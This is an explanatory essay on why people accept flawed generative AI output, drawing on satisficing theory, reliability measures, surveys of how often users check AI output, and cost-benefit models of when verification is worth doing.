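# "Good enough" AI: how accepting flawed output affects checking, oversight and demand for reliability

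## What does "good enough" mean, and what is claimed about AI?

Generative AI systems, which produce text, code or images on request, make mistakes, and many users know this but use the output anyway. For example, an office worker asks a chatbot to summarize a 40-page supplier report in one page for a colleague, glances at the result, sees sensible headings and fluent sentences, and sends it. Checking the summary against the report would have taken most of an hour. The colleague only wanted the gist, so a wrong figure may never matter.

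Accepting flawed AI output is not obviously foolish when the errors matter little. The worry is that if very many people do it every day, they may stop checking altogether, even in work where a wrong figure does matter. AI companies may then put less effort into removing errors, because their customers tolerate them. Erhardt Graeff writes in *The AI Bargain* (2026) that AI will be "just good enough that we won't give it up."

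### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, set out a theory of good-enough choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He criticized the textbook idea of "economic man", who knows the options, can work out what follows from each, and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations when a choice is at all complex. In chess, for example, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, Simon could reduce the number worth examining to fewer than 100.

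His more everyday example is the sale of a house. A seller decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. This is the seller's aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000. Someone might have offered $25,000 the following week, but waiting to find out would have meant refusing an acceptable offer.

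Simon called this procedure satisficing, a word he was already using in a 1956 sequel to the paper. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, he again described it as searching until an option meets the aspiration level, then choosing that option.

A rational person might settle for a good enough option because searching for a better one takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* presents the argument that reasoning which looks poor when one ignores the effort involved can look sensible once one counts it. Many economists calculated when to stop searching by weighing the likely gain from a little more search against the time and effort it would take. Simon thought that this missed the point. To work out the best possible acceptance price, the house seller would need virtually complete information about future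 offers, which no ordinary seller has. A seller can instead start high, watch the offers, and adjust the price until an offer meets it, without calculating any probabilities. Similarly, the office worker would need to know how often such summaries are wrong to calculate whether a check is worth an hour, and almost certainly does not know.

Aspiration levels also change. People come to expect more when satisfactory options are easy to find, and settle for less when such options are hard to find. Simon called this a "vague principle".

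The case for satisficing weakens as the possible loss grows. *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), a blog essay on Simon's autobiography, describes the case as obvious for choosing a restaurant, less obvious for choosing a university, and perhaps "flatly unpersuasive" when the outcome can affect life and death.

A second difficulty arises when people can't judge the quality of output by looking at it. The house seller can see the price on an offer, but a summary doesn't show the office worker how accurate it is. Simon allowed for choices with several criteria, each with its own threshold, and a summary has at least three: length, tone and accuracy. The worker can judge only the first two at a glance. Simon's 1955 rule is quite strict here, since it tells the chooser to find an option *all* of whose possible outcomes are satisfactory. An unchecked summary might be accurate or might contain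 a wrong figure, so by that rule it doesn't pass until the worker has either checked it or decided that a wrong figure would be acceptable too. Much of what people call satisficing with AI is looser than this, because they accept output that looks good enough without doing either.

### Karpf on generative AI

Dave Karpf, an academic who writes about technology and politics, applied Simon's term "satisficing" to chatbots in May 2023. In *On Generative AI and Satisficing*, he predicted that ChatGPT would be "marvelous for satisficing behavior and detrimental for everything else." His main example is a family trip to Disney World. A chatbot will propose roughly the trip that everyone takes, which Karpf considers fine because planning is a chore and the standard trip will do, though he advises checking that the plan is not out of date. He argued that satisficing may be enough for a basic contract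 or a simple complaint, but that people will want more when they face a potentially fatal diagnosis or a tricky point of law.

Karpf thought of the AI systems of 2023 as generators of clichés. Their successors can do far more, but this does not undermine his distinction between tasks where anything above a modest standard will do and tasks where each further improvement is worth having.

A later post, *Five things I believe about actually-existing AI today*, restates the idea, calling AI a "satisficing technology" suited to writing minutes of routine calls and long reports that nobody was ever going to read. Karpf argues that in journalism or medicine, owners set the threshold for good enough, not the people who do the work, their editors or hospital administrators. In his view, those owners care about little beyond immediate returns. If Karpf is right, one person sets the standard for much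 AI output and someone else lives with the result, unlike Simon's seller, who was choosing a price for his own house.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

"People accept flawed AI output" can describe at least four situations, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

"Good enough" can mean tolerating a known error rate. Suppose a firm compares 200 AI summaries with their originals, finds a mistake in six of them, and decides that 3% is acceptable for internal mail. The decision may be a bad one, but it is informed, because the firm knows roughly how often the summaries are wrong.

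*Not checking* means using an AI output without first trying to find out whether it is right. Checking can range from looking up one figure to redoing the whole task, and the office worker did almost none. Some people don't check because they would not mind a mistake, and others would mind very much but assume there isn't one. The firm that tolerates 3% may still check every summary that mentions money.

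Each user has a personal threshold for when an AI answer is good enough. In *When AI Output Becomes "Good Enough"* (2026), Bo Hyun Hong, who interviewed university students about their use of AI, imagines two students who receive nearly identical answers to the same assignment. One accepts the answer and moves on, while the other compares it with outside sources and revises it. Their essays may be equally polished, so a teacher who sees only the essays cannot tell the students' thresholds apart.

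A good-enough norm is a shared expectation within a group that its members may use AI output of a certain quality as it is. In an office with such a norm, a colleague who spends an hour checking output has to explain why. The norm can persist after the people who started it have left, whereas a person can revise a private threshold alone after one embarrassing mistake.

Counting how many people skip checks therefore does not show whether skipping is a norm among them, or whether they know how often the output is wrong.

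### Reliability, stakes and oversight

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct output across repeated use. It differs from capability, which is the hardest thing the system can do, and a highly capable system can still be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) start by noting that models have reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a programming contest and contributed to machine-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They tested current models on elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

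A drop of that kind is unsurprising, because the chance of at least one error grows with each answer. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right (0.97<sup>4</sup>) and a less than 5% chance of getting a hundred in a row right. A person who relies on the system all year will therefore see errors that a person who tries it once or twice probably won't.

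An average success rate also leaves out things a user would want to know about a system's reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means behaving the same way on repeated runs, and robustness means holding up when conditions change a little. Predictability means that the system's stated confidence tracks its success, and safety, in their narrow sense, means that failures do limited damage. They measure the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of runs in which a system succeeds at a task. The result is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

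Take two assistants that are each right 90% of the time over ten equally common kinds of task. One always succeeds at nine kinds and always fails at the tenth, say reading tables. It scores 1. The other fails at random, one run in ten, whatever the task, and scores 0.64. Their accuracy is identical, but the user of the table-blind assistant can learn to read the tables personally and leave the rest alone, while the user of the erratic one must check everything or take a chance on everything. (The example also shows why consistency alone is too little to ask for. Always failing at tables is perfectly consistent.)

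Stakes are how much is lost if an error goes through, and who bears the loss. The supplier summary has low stakes for the worker who sends it. If the colleague uses it to choose between two suppliers, the stakes are higher, and the company bears them.

Oversight covers the arrangements that let people notice, stop or correct what an AI system does, such as approval steps, activity logs and a named person with the power to switch it off. Checking is often part of it. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that the human is part of the system whose reliability is in question. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and someone carries out the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed. An organisation can have a human approver at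 every step and still have very little oversight if the approvers accept whatever they receive.

### The claim, link by link

With these terms in place, the worry about good-enough AI becomes a chain of four claims:

1. People accept AI output that they know may be flawed, in work where little depends on it.
2. Acceptance turns into a habit of not checking, and in groups into a norm.
3. The habit reaches work where errors are costly.
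4. Buyers who tolerate errors weaken the pressure on AI companies to supply reliable systems.

Few dispute that people accept flawed output in minor work, but it is less clear how much they accept and how knowingly. One way acceptance could become a habit is through experience, since each unchecked summary that causes no trouble seems like a reason to skip the next check. Simon's moving aspiration level should have the opposite effect, because people who find good output easy to get should start asking for better. But this applies only to quality they can see, so errors they don't notice give them no reason to raise their standards.

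Most of the harm would come from accepting flawed output in high-stakes work. Karpf fears that people will ignore the tools' limitations and build the tools into social systems where they do not belong. Flawed output can also reach high-stakes work without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a worker sends a summary as a rough guide, and a colleague pastes two paragraphs of it into a paper for the board. The stakes are now higher, but the summary has already passed the stage at which it would have been checked.

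The claim about the market is somewhat separate from the claim that users grow careless, so refuting one would not refute the other. Companies would have just as little reason to reduce errors if buyers knew the exact error rate and were content with it. Users could also grow careless while companies improved their products as fast as they could, and the rapid improvement might even be the cause.

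### The opposing view

There is a good case that skipping checks on minor work does not lead people to skip them on important work. On this view, a worker who leaves a minor summary unchecked is using judgement, and will use the same judgement to decide that a contract needs checking. Checking everything equally would waste effort on trivia and probably leave too little time for the work that matters. So skipping minor checks is no evidence that a worker will skip important ones, and may even free up the time to do them.

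In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how people deal with false statements by chatbots, some participants say they decide whether to check an answer by considering how serious a mistake would be. The long-term users in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) go further and assume output is wrong until they have checked it. When checking is too much work, they stop using AI for that task but keep using it for others. If that is typical, tolerance of errors has a natural limit, because people stop using AI for a task at about the point where its errors would start to harm them.

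The argument also applies to the market. Hospitals, banks and law firms have a lot to lose from errors and plenty of money to spend on avoiding them. They can test a system before buying it, write penalties into the contract, and change supplier. A company that wants their business has to compete on reliability, even if its other customers tolerate errors. The resulting improvements may well reach those other customers too, such as people using AI to plan a holiday.

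Both sides can see the same worker sending the same unchecked page as support for their view. They disagree about three assumptions in the opposing view. The first is that people can tell high stakes from low ones when they decide whether to check, which the example of the summary that reached the board calls into question. The second is that buyers can tell a reliable system from one that only does well in a demonstration. The third is that whoever decides how much to check also bears the loss. A worker who sends a summary to someone else, or an owner who sets the threshold for a newsroom or a hospital ward, may match the checking closely to their own stakes and leave out what others could lose.

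## How much error do people accept, and how often do they check?

Most people who use AI output know it may contain mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults from 8 to 14 May 2025, with a sample that matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. 70% of respondents said generative AI tools make mistakes sometimes, often or very often, and only 2% said never. Users were about as aware of mistakes as non-users.

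People can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing how many to expect. When Kelley and colleagues asked what else people would like to learn, some wanted an error rate, and one wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong." These respondents are more like the office worker with the supplier report than the firm that had measured its error rate.

### How much accuracy people want

For *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) surveyed 300 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia about how accurate they want AI to be at work and in their personal lives. They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that finds people for online studies. The paper dates from February 2026, but participants answered in September 2024, so their answers concern much weaker AI systems than today's.

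Respondents rated how important it is that the AI tools they use for work "provide accurate information or outputs", on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". They then did the same for the tools they use in personal life. Among the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1% called accuracy extremely important at work and 8.8% in personal life. If one adds the people who answered "very important", the shares rise to 67% and 33%. (The paper's figures don't explain why only 170 people remain. Its table of missing answers shows that 14.0% skipped the work question and 14.3% the personal one, which would remove at most 85 of the 300, not 130.)

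Besanson and Todeschini asked people how important accuracy was at work, not how many errors they would accept, and let them decide what "accurate" means. Only 24.1% gave the top answer, but 95% called accuracy at least moderately important. Someone who chose "very important" might accept one wrong answer in a hundred or none at all, so the 24.1% figure doesn't show that the other three quarters tolerate errors at work.

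They also found that people who relied heavily on AI at work were less likely to set a stricter standard there than in their personal lives. They tentatively suggest that heavy users are comfortable with occasional errors. It could equally be that people who were already comfortable with errors hand more of their work to AI.

Programmers have answered a more useful question, and much more recently. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), from the company behind a popular question-and-answer site for programmers, drew 30,903 responses. Of these respondents, 14,304 said how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work, by picking one of six answers:

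| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, important decisions included | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

About a third of these programmers trust AI output only for low-stakes work, and very few trust it for important decisions. That fits the opposing view that people save their caution for work that needs it, at least as a description of what programmers think they do. The largest group trusts output that is easy to verify, but their answers don't show what they do when verifying is hard, or whether they check the easy cases or just feel reassured because they could.

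Our World in Data (2026), which republishes some of the survey's results, warns that the respondents are not a random sample of developers. Anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

### How often people say they check

Kelley and colleagues also asked whether people check AI results and, if so, why and how. Respondents answered in their own words, and one of the researchers sorted the 890 usable answers into categories. About 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do and 28% who gave a general yes. The other 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

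Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, from a 2025 study with the consulting firm KPMG, reports that 66% of employees who use AI have used its output in their work without evaluating it. This figure has become the usual evidence that people use AI carelessly. The study also found that 56% have made mistakes at work because of AI.

The 66% of people who have ever used an output unchecked can overlap with the 75% who check at least sometimes, so the two figures do not conflict. A worker who checks nine outputs out of ten belongs to both groups. If both figures held for the same 100 people, at least 41 of them would belong to both groups (66 + 75 − 100).

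The other answers are compatible too. In the Melbourne survey, 66% have skipped a check, so 34% never have. In the American survey, 13% said they always check, and some of the 28% who gave a general yes may have meant the same, so the share who never skip a check should be between 13% and 41%. The Melbourne figure of 34% falls within that range. The comparison is rough, because the Melbourne figure covers employees at work in many countries and the American one covers anything people use AI for.

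Companies with something to sell have also run surveys, and their headline figures need careful reading. Resume Now, which sells a résumé-writing tool, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults in December 2025 for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*. In the survey, 40% said they review AI output every time and 25% most of the time. The headline figure, the 35% who "rarely or only occasionally" review it, combines the 18% who usually trust output as it is with the 17% who review it only when something seems off. Only 40% of the sample had used AI for work, yet the answers about reviewing add up to 100%. Either only about 400 people answered the question, or people who had never used AI for work answered it too.

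The same company published a much more reassuring result in August 2026. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of workers rely on their own judgment or that of coworkers and managers before turning to AI. But a worker could do that and still never check what the AI produces.

In a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells software for checking code, 96% of developers said they do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (recording it as part of a project). Sonar has a commercial interest in publicizing this gap. The gap is also less alarming than it looks, because developers who check everything except throwaway scripts would count as not always checking. They can reasonably decide that some code isn't worth reading even if they doubt that it works.

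Engineers appear far more diligent in a survey by Omni Calculator, a maker of online calculators. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports that 6% of respondents trust AI output without hesitation and nearly nine in ten verify it before relying on it. The sample of just over 400 people included students, though the headline mentions only engineers.

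The share of people who say they always check ranges from 13% among the American public to 48% among Sonar's developers. Some of that difference is probably real, because developers have more to lose from bad code than most people do from a bad holiday plan. Some may come from the form of the question, since it's easier to tick "every time" on a list than to volunteer "always" in your own words.

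### What people mean by checking

A person who says they check AI output may have glanced at it or redone the whole task. In July and August 2025, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty got closer to what people actually do by asking scientists who write code, most of them at US universities, about one recent task for which they had used AI (*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 2026). One question was, "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?"

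Scientists ran the code in 52.8% of the 506 usable accounts, inspected its results in 22.5%, and read the code itself in 19.4%. They mentioned a suite of automated tests in only 2.8%, and asked a colleague or supervisor to look at the code in 2.0%. They described a single method in about half the accounts.

Running code shows whether it crashes, but is a poor way to check whether its results are right. For example, a scientist might ask for a script that merges two tables of patient data. The script could finish without an error message but drop every patient whose ID contains a typing mistake, so a scientist who checked only that it ran would have the wrong data.

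Some of this predates AI. Fewer than a third of these scientists regularly used unit tests, which automatically check that a small piece of code gives the expected result. The researchers also counted only methods that people wrote down, so the true shares are probably higher. More worryingly, the scientists' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to how far they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could do the task alone. People's ratings of how well they check AI output may therefore largely reflect how good they think the AI is.

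Members of the public check even more loosely. About a quarter of Kelley and colleagues' respondents compare AI results with other sources, such as websites found through a search engine. Another 11% check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. People who wait for output to look suspicious are again satisficing in the loose sense. They accept output because it looks good enough, so a wrong figure in a fluent summary will not prompt them to check.

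The number of errors that get through depends on how thorough the checks are as well as how often people check. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share that a person checks, and *d* the share of errors that a check catches. If the person is as likely to check a wrong output as a right one, and uses every output not found to be wrong, then the undetected error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong and still get used, is *e*(1 − *cd*). Suppose two people check every output of a system that is wrong 5% of the time. One runs thorough tests that catch 90% of errors, and has an undetected error rate of 0.5%. The other skims, catches 20% of errors, and has a rate of 4%.

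Surveys of checking give at best a rough idea of *c* and almost none of *d*. Few people can remember how many of last month's chatbot answers they checked, and people like to appear careful. Employees who admit to using output they never evaluated are therefore somewhat more believable than those who say they check. They have little motive to make this up, while some of those who report checking may be giving the answer that sounds responsible. Logs of what users of coding agents approve avoid the problems of self-reporting, but they cover only one kind of user.

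### Do people who trust AI check it less?

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, about 70% of them students and most of them in computing or engineering. On a five-point agreement scale, about 37% agreed with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", and 67% agreed with "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it".

The correlation between the trust and checking ratings was 0.01, which indicates almost no linear relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so a strong tendency to check less as trust rises is unlikely. Pyae concludes that frequent users check routinely, whether or not they trust the system.

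This result is a little fragile. Pyae repeated the analysis without five people who had given the same answer to all ten rating questions and may not have been reading them. The correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Someone who ticks 4 throughout reports both high trust and a lot of checking, so a few careless respondents can hide a negative relation among everyone else. Trusting users may well check slightly less. Pyae also measured each attitude with only one question, and the noise in such measurements tends to make real relations look weaker.

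Many students also don't always check AI output. When Pyae asked which kinds they always verify, 68% named factual content, 52% numbers and 48% work-related output. Many of these students may not have had a job, which could explain why fewer than half always verify work-related output.

Comparing different people cannot show whether acceptance turns into a habit, because that claim is about how one person changes over time. Pyae's users could routinely check answers now and still stop after another year of good ones. A few of Kelley and colleagues' respondents described such a change. One wrote, "At first I would check the results of AI", and said that long use had made them more trusting. Others said they don't check because they use AI only for entertainment or unimportant tasks. Some said checking defeats the purpose of a time-saving tool, and one blamed laziness.

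People who skip checks because the task is unimportant are behaving as the opposing view says, and would be expected to start checking when the task becomes important, but people who skip them because past answers were good may keep skipping them even then. Kelley and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason, so their survey can't show which is more common.

### Is checking becoming less common?

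None of these surveys repeats the same question about checking with comparable groups each year, so there is no direct measure of whether checking is falling. Surveys have tracked trust for longer, and for several years it fell while use grew. Melbourne Business School compared its results with a survey of the same 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The share of employees using AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, but trust in AI had tended to fall.

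Programmers show the same pattern. Among respondents to Stack Overflow's survey, use of AI tools grew from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. More developers actively distrusted that accuracy that year (46%) than trusted it, as ADTmag (2026) notes, and 66% complained of AI solutions that were almost right.

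Reported trust in AI rose sharply between Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 surveys, mostly because the answer options changed, though trust itself may also have risen. Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents in 2026 had some level of trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before (slightly below the 33% in press reports). In 2025 developers chose between degrees of trust and distrust. The 87% for 2026 includes everyone who trusts AI when the output is easy to verify, an answer that a developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could also have picked. Without that group the figure is 39%, which still includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks.

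Programmers may be checking AI answers less, though the evidence is slight. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 16% were visiting Stack Overflow more in order to check the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than the year before. They may be checking somewhere else.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) is the only study here that surveyed the same institution repeatedly. It surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. These increases may partly reflect who took part, because the groups were small, the participants changed between rounds, and the later groups contained more students. The researchers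 ran no statistical tests.

Hümmer and colleagues asked participants who used ChatGPT on four mathematical problems whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. They did not measure how often participants checked. On the most complex problem, belief that the solution was correct exceeded actual accuracy by about 35 percentage points, and confidence in being able to prove it was about 14 points lower than that belief. Some participants apparently accepted an answer as correct but doubted they could prove it.

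If people are checking less, better models could be a good reason. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time, and its user checks 60% of outputs and catches half the errors in them. By the formula above, the undetected error rate is 7%. Now suppose a better model is wrong 4% of the time, and the user checks 20% of outputs and still catches half the errors in them. The undetected error rate falls to 3.6%, about half the earlier rate, even though the user checks a third as many outputs.

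This reassuring result depends on the remaining errors being no harder to spot and no more harmful than the old ones. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who check only suspicious-looking results may not check an output whose errors are all subtle. People may also give a better model harder work, where it makes errors more often and each mistake does more damage. The user in the example meets fewer errors than before but now fails to catch 90% of them, up from 70%.

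## When does skipping the check make sense?

A check is worth making when it saves more than it costs. Suppose an AI output is wrong with probability *p*, a check catches the error with probability *d*, an error that goes through costs *L*, and the check costs *c*. (Here *c* is an amount of money or time, no longer the share of outputs that someone checks.) A person who skips the check expects to lose *pL*. A person who checks pays *c* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because some errors survive the check. Checking is therefore the cheaper option when

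*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

By this rule, the office worker who sent the supplier summary unchecked probably did the right thing. Suppose a check costs $40 in working time and catches 90% of errors, and an error would cost $100 because the colleague only wants the gist. The check is worth making only if such summaries are wrong more than 44% of the time. If the colleague will use the summary to choose a supplier, and an error could cost $20,000, the threshold drops to about 0.2%.

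The rule leaves out the cost of correcting an error once someone has found it. If a correction costs *r*, the condition becomes *pd*(*L* − *r*) > *c*. When correcting an error costs more than leaving it in, there is no reason to look for it.

### How a better model can let more errors through

If a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $400, checking is worthwhile only when the model's error rate is above 2 / (0.8 × 400), or 0.625%. A user who follows this rule would go from checking every output to checking none if the error rate fell from just above that threshold to just below it.

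| | Error rate just above 0.625% | Error rate just below 0.625% |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user check? | Yes | No |
| Undetected error rate | 0.125% | 0.625% |
| Cost of checking, per output | $2.00 | $0 |
| Expected loss from errors, per output | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Total cost, per output | $2.50 | $2.50 |

A slightly better model can thus lead to five times as many undetected errors, although the user is no worse off because the $2 saved on checking offsets the $2 increase in expected losses. Dropping a more effective check causes a larger increase in undetected errors. If the check caught 95% of errors, dropping it would multiply undetected errors by 20. In the example with the 80% check, the model's error rate would have to fall to 0.125% before undetected errors were as rare as when the user was checking.

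Users would stop checking at different points, because they differ in how much an error matters to them and how much work checking takes. Suppose the error rates below which they stop are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, and their checks still catch 80% of errors. When the model is wrong 2% of the time, everyone checks and 0.4% of outputs are undetected errors. By the time it improves to 1.25%, three eighths of users have stopped checking, and the undetected error rate has risen gradually to 0.625% instead of jumping. Further improvement lowers the rate, but it doesn't get back to 0.4% until the model is wrong only 0.5% of the time, so the model has to become four times as reliable before undetected errors fall below where they started.

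### Doing the work, delegating it, or delegating and checking

The rule takes for granted that AI does the work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can also do the task alone. The worker chooses how often to delegate to AI and how much effort, *s*, to put into checking what comes back. A detection function, *φ*(*s*), gives the chance of catching an error at each level of effort. It is zero when the worker makes no effort, and each further bit of effort adds less than the one before. A worker who catches an error redoes the task and may fail at it too. If the AI succeeds with probability *a* and the worker with probability *w*, a delegated task succeeds with probability

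*a* + (1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *w*.

The worker and the institution that employs them both gain from success and lose from failure. The worker bears the burden of the effort and decides whether to make it. The institution has more at stake but bears only part of that burden.

In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution gains 14 or loses 12, and it bears 30% of the worker's costs. A worker who does the task alone succeeds 75% of the time. The table applies these values to two workers, a poor checker and a good checker, who can each do the task alone at a cost of 1. At full effort, the poor checker would catch 17% of the AI's errors and the good checker would catch 67%.

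| Worker | AI's success rate | Worker's best choice | Success rate of the work | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checker | 65% | Work alone | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Poor checker | 70% | Delegate without checking | 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Good checker | 65% | Delegate and check | 81% | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Good checker | 70% | Delegate and check | 83% | 4.8 | 9.3 |

When the AI improves from 65% to 70%, the poor checker stops working alone and starts sending unchecked output. The worker loses 0.7 because more tasks fail, but saves the whole effort of 1. The institution loses 1.3 from the extra failures and saves only 0.3. In the model, workers know exactly how often the AI succeeds and choose what is best for them, yet the quality of the institution's work still falls.

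In this example, the poor checker switches abruptly from delegating no tasks to delegating all of them when the AI's success rate passes 67.9%. This happens because, for any given level of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is either none or all. Huang and colleagues also try a version that penalizes delegation more heavily as its share grows, and there workers delegate some tasks before delegating all of them. Mixing easy and hard tasks also blurs the boundaries. Neither change removes the institution's loss.

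A worker who gets better at checking can also harm the institution. Suppose the poor checker improves until a full-effort check would catch 42% of errors. The worker now slightly prefers delegating to the AI and checking its output to working alone, even when the AI succeeds only 65% of the time. But the finished work succeeds slightly less often than before, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0. The institution benefits only when workers are better at checking than this.

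The fivefold jump from the simple rule does not appear in the basic version of this model, because workers can reduce their checking gradually. As the AI improves from 65% to 70%, the good checker puts in somewhat less effort, but the share of tasks with an undetected AI error still falls, from 13.6% to 12.6%. A jump requires a check that takes some minimum effort, such as finding and opening the supplier's report before comparing a single figure. When Huang and colleagues change the model so that the first bit of effort is disproportionately burdensome, workers do switch abruptly between checking and not checking. Whether a better AI leads to more undetected errors therefore depends partly on whether a small amount of checking is useful.

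Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using records of clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI. In their example, one clinician read 38 cases, and a reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 44.7% right alone and 39.5% right with AI, in about two thirds of the time. The AI alone got 36.8% right. According to the model's equations, this clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors and spent 62% as long on checking as on reading an X-ray unaided. Huang and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a test of the model. The result is too fragile to serve as a test, because the clinician with AI got only one more case right than the AI alone.

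### Why checking is costly

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, compares checking AI output to supervising a fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears no responsibility for either (*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, 2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association in November 2026).

Checking is a burden partly because it takes time. A worker who finds an error has to correct it and then check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix an error they had identified if the fix took more work. It can also be hard to stay motivated, because writing produces visible progress while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong.

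The cognitive burden is the hardest to quantify. Someone writing a summary can usually tell when it is finished, or at least good enough, but someone checking one has to decide what to check and how, without knowing whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If the checker has found nothing so far, the summary may be sound, or they may have looked in the wrong places. Feigh compares this to airport security, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that none are present.

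In principle, the rule gives a stopping point. Suppose an output has a 5% chance of containing an error, a missed error would cost $400, and each check again costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. The first check is worth $16 on average. If it finds nothing, the chance that an error remains falls to about 1%, and a second check is worth $3.33, still more than it costs. If that also finds nothing, a third would be worth only 67 cents, so the checker should stop. But this calculation requires knowing how often such outputs are wrong, how good each check is, and whether the second check would find what the first one missed. Feigh's worker knows none of these things, so has to satisfice, and will probably stop when the output feels safe or time runs out.

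Feigh does not claim that checking always cancels the gains from AI, and the article cites real productivity gains in office work. It also mentions a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster, though the tools they used were much weaker than today's.

Employers can make checks cheaper in ways that also make them less effective. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that expert reviewers who resign may be replaced by junior colleagues who trust AI output more and sign it off quickly. This would lower both the cost of a check, *c*, and the share of errors it catches, *d*.

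### When the rule misleads

People rarely know *p*, the chance that an output is wrong. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, some Americans asked for this number. Experience is a poor way to learn it when errors are rare. A model that is wrong 2% of the time still produces 100 good outputs in a row 13% of the time, so a run that long is weak evidence that a user can stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.625% threshold, the user would need to check about 480 outputs perfectly and find no errors. People who don't check learn even less, since they notice only the errors that cause visible trouble.

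Some users could not estimate *p* even by checking. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that people without the background to judge legal language or complex code may not recognise a failure. They may find no errors and take that as evidence that there are none.

A modest overestimate of *p* can leave both the worker and the institution worse off. In the model of Huang and colleagues, suppose the poor checker believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. The worker delegates without checking and gets a payoff of 3.1 instead of the 3.5 from working alone. The institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 4.9.

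The loss, *L*, is often just as uncertain, because it depends on what people later do with the output. Suppose an error costs $10 in 99 cases out of 100 and $39,000 in the other, when someone pastes the summary into a paper for the board. The average loss is about $400, but a worker who has seen only the ordinary cases will estimate it at $10. If a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, that worker will think checking is worthwhile only when more than 25% of outputs are wrong. With the true average, the threshold is 0.625%.

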